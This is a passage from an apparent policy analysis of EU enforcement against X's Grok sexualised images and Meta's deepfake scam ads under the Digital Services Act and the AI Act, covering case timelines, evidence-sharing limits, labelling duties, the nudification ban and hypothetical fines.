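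Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out other limits. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not look at the prompts, so the figure includes invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. Not every such image would legally count as child sexual abuse material. The total covers all of X, with no separate figure for the EU.

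Two other studies broadly support CCDH's findings but not its exact figures. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images sexualised women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of about 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

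The exact number of images matters less to the legal case than what X did about them. According to Holyrood, 29 of the 101 images CCDH found were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January. DG CONNECT can ask X for its own counts, the prompts, the removal times and the share of users in the EU, which would be better evidence than any outside estimate.

### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examines X's three published yearly risk reports and finds that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. X had been building the chatbot into its service since 2024. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues, partly from corporate law, that X had to assess it because it is either part of X's service or a "related system".

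This is convincing for the Grok account on X, where the request, the image and the audience are all on the designated service. It is less certain for the separate Grok app and website, where people can generate images in private. The Commission has confined its case to Grok's functions within X, so it does not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to the app and website.

Vergnolle also found that X's approach to protecting minors in its reports focused mainly on checking ages and controlling access to the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Effective controls could justify that rating, but X reached it without examining a tool that could produce the material on request. This is a serious gap in the assessment, regardless of the true number of images.

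### X's response and the present state

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X restricted Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not apply to the Grok app or website. On 1 February, The Star reported that people without a subscription could still use Grok to undress others.

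Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors and said that people who use Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who upload it. Articles 34 and 35 concern the service's design and its provider's precautions, so punishing users does not address the Commission's case.

The Commission said in January that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to X. It has announced none, possibly because X made changes before the case opened. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's log listed no preliminary findings or commitments on Grok. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the investigation as open. A separate ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

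### Deepfake scams on Facebook and Instagram

The Meta case has gone further and concerns AI content that other people made. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of such advertisements, shown to EU users billions of times. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. Clicking on an advertisement typically led to a fraudulent page, which might ask for payment details.

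According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess how likely and severe this risk was, or look closely enough at scammers' recurring tactics, including impersonation. The risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports, and the Commission sees evidence that the company failed to learn from experience. The Commission also found that Meta was weak at detecting fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools to report them.

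The Commission proposes that Meta:

- verify who is behind each advertisement;
- make it easy to report suspected scams in large numbers;
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments;
- exchange warning signals with trusted third parties, including banks;
- train and equip its human reviewers properly;
- detect and act on scam advertisements both before and after users report them.

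Verifying advertisers works however the video was made. The remedies do not include deepfake labels, which scammers would leave off. The Commission also does not have to prove that a particular advertisement came from an AI system, which would be difficult. It only has to show that Meta neglected a tactic it had ample opportunity to study. The Commission has not published a count of the AI-made advertisements, so its findings give little indication of how much generative AI has added to the fraud.

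Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now read the file and reply. The file includes public evidence, Meta's answers to information requests, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators passed on.

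### How long cases take

The DSA sets no deadline for closing a case, as PPC Land (2026) notes. The Commission's dates allow a comparison.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Length to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and deceptive design | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025, €120 million | 23.5 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026, €550 million | 28 months |
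| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026, €200 million | 19 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | None | 31 months, open |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None published | None | 10 months, open |

The Grok case is not yet unusually long, since the part of the December 2023 case against X that concerns illegal content and recommender systems has been open for almost three years. But the Commission has already gone longer without preliminary findings than it did in X's transparency case (about seven months) or Temu's (about nine). A Grok decision would come in late August 2027 if the case takes as long overall as Temu's, or in January 2028 if it takes as long as X's transparency case.

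### Speed, Washington and the courts

Critics say that this is too slow. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh calls on the Commission to do more against AI-generated sexual images and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into them. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that BEUC had asked the Commission to speed up the Meta investigation. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect on disinformation or addictive design if the Commission cannot enforce the law on child sexual abuse material, where illegality is least in doubt. The 2024 requests support the criticism, since the Commission asked X for its generative AI risk assessments in May of that year, about twenty months before it opened a case about a missing one.

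The Commission's best defence is that its decisions have to survive in court. The €120 million fine against X was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. It concerned an inadequate advertising archive, obstacles to researchers and the blue checkmark, which users could buy without a meaningful identity check. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Meanwhile, the Commission accepted corrective measures proposed by X on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Those measures address the 2025 decision and do not settle the Grok case.

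The US government has taken X's side. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms", and the Trump administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X before the General Court, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that it had "a solid case" and plenty of evidence. The jurisdiction argument looks weak in X's case, because X has an Irish establishment and more than twice as many EU users as designation requires.

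It is harder to judge whether the pressure has slowed the Commission. Both companies it fined under the DSA in 2026, Temu and AliExpress, belong to Chinese groups, while Meta has received several sets of preliminary findings but no fine. That pattern is consistent with Washington's threats deterring fines against American companies. But the Commission opened the Grok case seven weeks after fining X, and it issued the scam findings against Meta while the dispute over X's fine was still in court. There have been only three fines, so differences between the cases could also explain the pattern.

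Building a solid case takes time because the company must be able to reply and the Commission must test its evidence. That is a weaker justification for going ten months without preliminary findings on whether X wrote a particular report before a particular launch. In its first X case, the Commission decided the transparency points while it continued to investigate illegal content. It could do the same with Grok by ruling on the missing assessment first and leaving the effectiveness of X's filters and the new recommender system for later.

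## When the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both apply

A chatbot inside a social network falls under both the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA governs the service and its effects on users and society, while the AI Act governs the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, much as product safety law governs a machine. The AI Act's duties fall mainly on "providers" and "deployers", whose definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

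The Grok case under the DSA concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot to its network. An AI Act case about similar images would concern whether the provider had released a system without adequate safeguards. A company can therefore break one law without breaking the other. For example, if its image tool has excellent filters but it never made an ad hoc risk assessment, it may have broken only the DSA.

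### The original bridge

The 2024 AI Act connects the two laws in four of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under recital 118, AI systems and models built into designated services are subject to the DSA's risk management rules. The provider is then presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding obligations, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Recital 119 concerns chatbots as search engines. According to recitals 120 and 136, marking AI content helps designated services find and reduce the risks of spreading it, especially around elections. Under recital 136, a label does not affect whether content is legal, so a platform must still process a complaint about a labelled deepfake.

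The presumption covers only "corresponding" obligations. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which resembles Articles 34 and 35 DSA. A platform that has properly examined how its model misleads voters should not have to repeat the work. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks of these models, which a social network's DSA report would rarely cover in any depth. The presumption also does not help a provider that fails to watermark its images, since the DSA has no equivalent duty for the maker of a generator.

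### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made part of this link between the two acts legally binding. Under the new Article 75(1)(b) of the AI Act, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, designated services. This applies even when a designated social network builds its chatbot on another company's model. The rule covers the system's provider and any deployer in the same corporate group. An outside deployer, such as an advertising agency that uses the chatbot, remains under its national authority.

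Article 75(1)(a) gives the AI Office authority over a second category of systems, those whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain products and public uses. This category includes Google's Gemini app and the separate Grok app, neither of which the Commission has designated under the DSA. The AI Office can therefore act against chatbots outside the DSA's strictest tier.

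The AI Office's procedure closely follows the DSA's, from information requests and inspections to preliminary findings and fines. It can also have an AI system withdrawn from the market or recalled, after notifying the national authority concerned. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

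According to Recital 32 of the amending regulation, the "first point of entry" for supervising AI systems in designated services is the DSA risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit. DG CONNECT's DSA teams read these and may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether a prohibition in the AI Act applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

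This order is sensible when the company has written a good report, but it works badly when the report leaves out the AI system, as X's did with Grok. The AI Office would then be waiting for an analysis that does not exist. The binding articles do not require it to wait, and it should then send its own questions at once.

### Evidence that cannot cross the corridor

The AI Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission, and the teams enforcing the AI Act and the DSA both work in DG CONNECT. But they cannot freely share a company's documents, because Article 75a(8) limits the use of information collected under the AI Office's new powers to the purposes of the AI Act. This limit would apply even if the AI Office obtained internal tests that would be valuable in a DSA case about weak mitigation, such as tests showing that a platform's image filter fails in 40% of attempts.

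Recital 32 is more permissive and would allow evidence obtained under either law to be used under the other if the company agrees. But Article 75a(8) contains no exception for consent, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A company that had agreed to the transfer might therefore still challenge the evidence in court after being fined. The amending regulation covers the transfer of evidence from a DSA case to the AI Office only in the recital, which requires the company's consent.

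It is safer for each team to request the documents itself, under its own law. This adds some weeks, but a company has little reason to consent to the use of evidence against it. The limit does not apply to published risk reports, outside audits or tests that officials run on the public version of a chatbot, because officials do not obtain these through the AI Office's powers. It is less clear whether the limit covers opinions that the AI Office may give the DSA teams, since an opinion based on protected documents could bring their contents into the DSA file indirectly.

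### Labelling a deepfake, step by step

The two laws depend on each other most for labels. Take a realistic fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure.

The provider of the video generator acts first. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires it to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised the code as appropriate. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026.

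If a communications agency made the video for a client, the agency is a deployer, and Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires it to disclose that the video is artificial. A lighter disclosure is enough for evidently satirical or artistic work. But a private person who makes the same video as a prank is not a deployer and has no such duty.

The platform acts last, by adding a visible label under Article 35(1)(k) DSA. If it reads the generator's mark, it can show viewers this label even when the uploader disclosed nothing. The AI Act does not require platforms to look for the mark, so this step depends on DG CONNECT enforcing Article 35, which lists labels as one possible measure rather than a fixed duty.

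Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators that reached the market from that day had to mark their output immediately, while providers of older generators had until 2 December. The extension covered only this marking duty, so deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August. An unmarked image that an older generator made in October is therefore not evidence that the generator's provider breached the marking duty.

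On 20 July, the Commission also published guidelines on Article 50. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as non-binding but meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

### The ban on nudification tools

A ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. For adults, Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, and are made without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in an existing EU directive. Consent is irrelevant to this second category, but national law may allow a defence for purposes such as medicine or science (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

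A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system whose purpose is to make such material, like an app that advertises undressing people. The second is to offer a general image tool without reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the prohibited output and correct misuse, when that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes to the system. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

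Most disputes about large companies will be over the safeguards test. Recital 12 lists possible measures, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers will probably rely on "sufficiently reduce", which sounds more lenient than the article's requirement to prevent the output "reliably". They must also plan for users who get around a filter without altering the system much, for instance by rewording a request.

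An enforcer could test a tool by making the same set of requests many times, along with reworded versions, and recording how often it produces prohibited images. Testing competing tools with the same requests would show roughly what the state of the art is. The enforcer should then report the failures and check a few weeks later whether the provider has corrected them.

The ban on adult material is narrower than the public debate about Grok might suggest because, according to recital 12, it does not cover partly nude pictures in which intimate parts are not exposed. Many of the bikini and underwear pictures that CCDH counted as sexualised would therefore fall outside it, although exposed buttocks count as intimate parts. The DSA has no such limit. Article 34 requires a platform to assess risks relating to gender-based violence, and thousands of unwanted bikini pictures of real women can be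 part of that risk.

The Commission also cannot use the ban against X for the images from December 2025 and January 2026, because the ban did not yet apply and EU law does not allow penalties under a rule that took effect after the conduct. The DSA case remains the way to deal with those images, while the AI Office can examine what Grok does from 2 December onwards.

The ban likely covers a provider's older systems too. A provider might argue that it doesn't, because "placing on the market" means the first time a system becomes available in the EU. But the legislators wrote no exception for older systems into the ban, although they gave older generators extra time to add marks. They also kept Article 5 applicable to older high-risk systems that are exempt from other parts of the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, are a good place to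 settle the point.

### An example: one image tool, two laws

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion runs a designated social network. In January 2027 it adds an image tool that it built itself, without first carrying out a risk assessment. Users can upload a photograph, type an instruction and post the result. The tool will edit photographs to make real people appear naked if asked, and its images carry no machine-readable mark.

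| Failure | Provisions | Who acts | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment before launch, and weak mitigation | Articles 34, 35 and 42 DSA | DG CONNECT's DSA teams | €600 million (6%) |
| Undresses real people, without adequate safeguards | Article 5(1)(ba) AI Act | AI Office | €700 million (7%) |
| No machine-readable mark | Article 50(2) AI Act | AI Office | €300 million (3%) |

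The AI Act also sets fixed amounts of €35 million for a prohibited practice and €15 million for missing marks. Large companies face the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher, so the percentages apply here. If an advertising agency used the tool to digitally undress a rival's spokeswoman, the agency's national authority could fine it as a deployer. A private user would face national criminal law instead.

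Together, the ceilings come to €1.6 billion, or 16% of turnover. The company should not expect a fine near that amount, partly because of the rule against double punishment (*ne bis in idem*). In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two authorities may still pursue the same facts under different laws if the overlap is foreseeable from clear rules, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the penalties as a whole match the seriousness of the offence. Under Recital 32, the authorities should likewise take account of a fine already imposed for the same conduct through a final decision.

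The first task is therefore to identify which conduct breaches both laws. The missing assessment and the missing marks are separate omissions, and each can be fined separately. Releasing the tool without working filters breaches both Article 35 DSA and Article 5 of the AI Act. Suppose the Commission fines the company €300 million under the DSA, of which €200 million is for the filters. If the AI Office later concludes that the filter failure deserves €350 million overall, it should add about €150 million. The recital contains no formula, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

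That calculation is possible only if the first decision shows how much of the fine relates to each failure. DG CONNECT would make the second case easier to defend by stating the split. An appeal adds another difficulty, because a fine still before the courts may not be "final" in the sense of the recital. The simplest solution would be to run both investigations in parallel and decide them together.

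### Would enforcing the DSA have been enough?

There is a good argument that the EU did not need a second law to deal with Grok on X. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act already covered the chatbot, and faster enforcement might have led X to test its image functions before releasing them. Enforcing the new ban would not obviously have been faster, because the AI Office would also have to gather evidence, issue preliminary findings and show that the safeguards were inadequate. That last step requires much the same expert argument as showing that mitigation was ineffective.

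The ban makes the legal position clearer. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on it, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". He also said that the EU is now stopping the harm "at source", whereas victims previously had to find an image and then seek a remedy (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

The argument for relying on the DSA is much weaker for standalone nudification apps. Tech Policy Press's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that regulators can use the DSA against AI tools inside the services it covers, as with Grok, but not against apps outside its scope.

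*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit for the German think tank Agora, gives some idea of the problem outside the largest platforms. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, the researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or covert pictures of women. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

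"Associated with" is a broad term here, so the one-in-six figure should not be read as the share who have had manipulated images made of them. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or roughly 3% of the women in the Parliament. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. For 37 members, search results remained although the content was gone or had perhaps never existed. Some members appear in several categories. The gateway pages are alarming in their own right, since they invite visitors to make an image of a named woman.

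The audit by Shultz and colleagues shows a serious problem on sites where nobody has to make a systemic risk assessment, and where the DSA mostly requires action only after someone reports an image. They also conclude that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites outside the DSA's strictest tier, but their method cannot establish this, because they chose the 200 sites in advance and did not search the large platforms for comparison. Grok's output on X shows that a designated service can produce millions of sexualised images within days.

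The ban applies in principle to the makers of these tools, but NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but a national authority may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous operator on another continent, however high the maximum fine is.

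The DSA becomes useful again here because people find these tools through large services, and an app store can remove a tool without knowing who runs it. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent DSA information requests to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

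DG CONNECT could also press Google today, under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, over search results for seized domains. Shultz and colleagues still found Google results for ten members of the Parliament that led to CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized in June, almost four months earlier. They recommend that search engines remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. They also want duties for payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, and they note that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act sets a fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours. Duties for payment providers and a fixed deadline would need new legislation.
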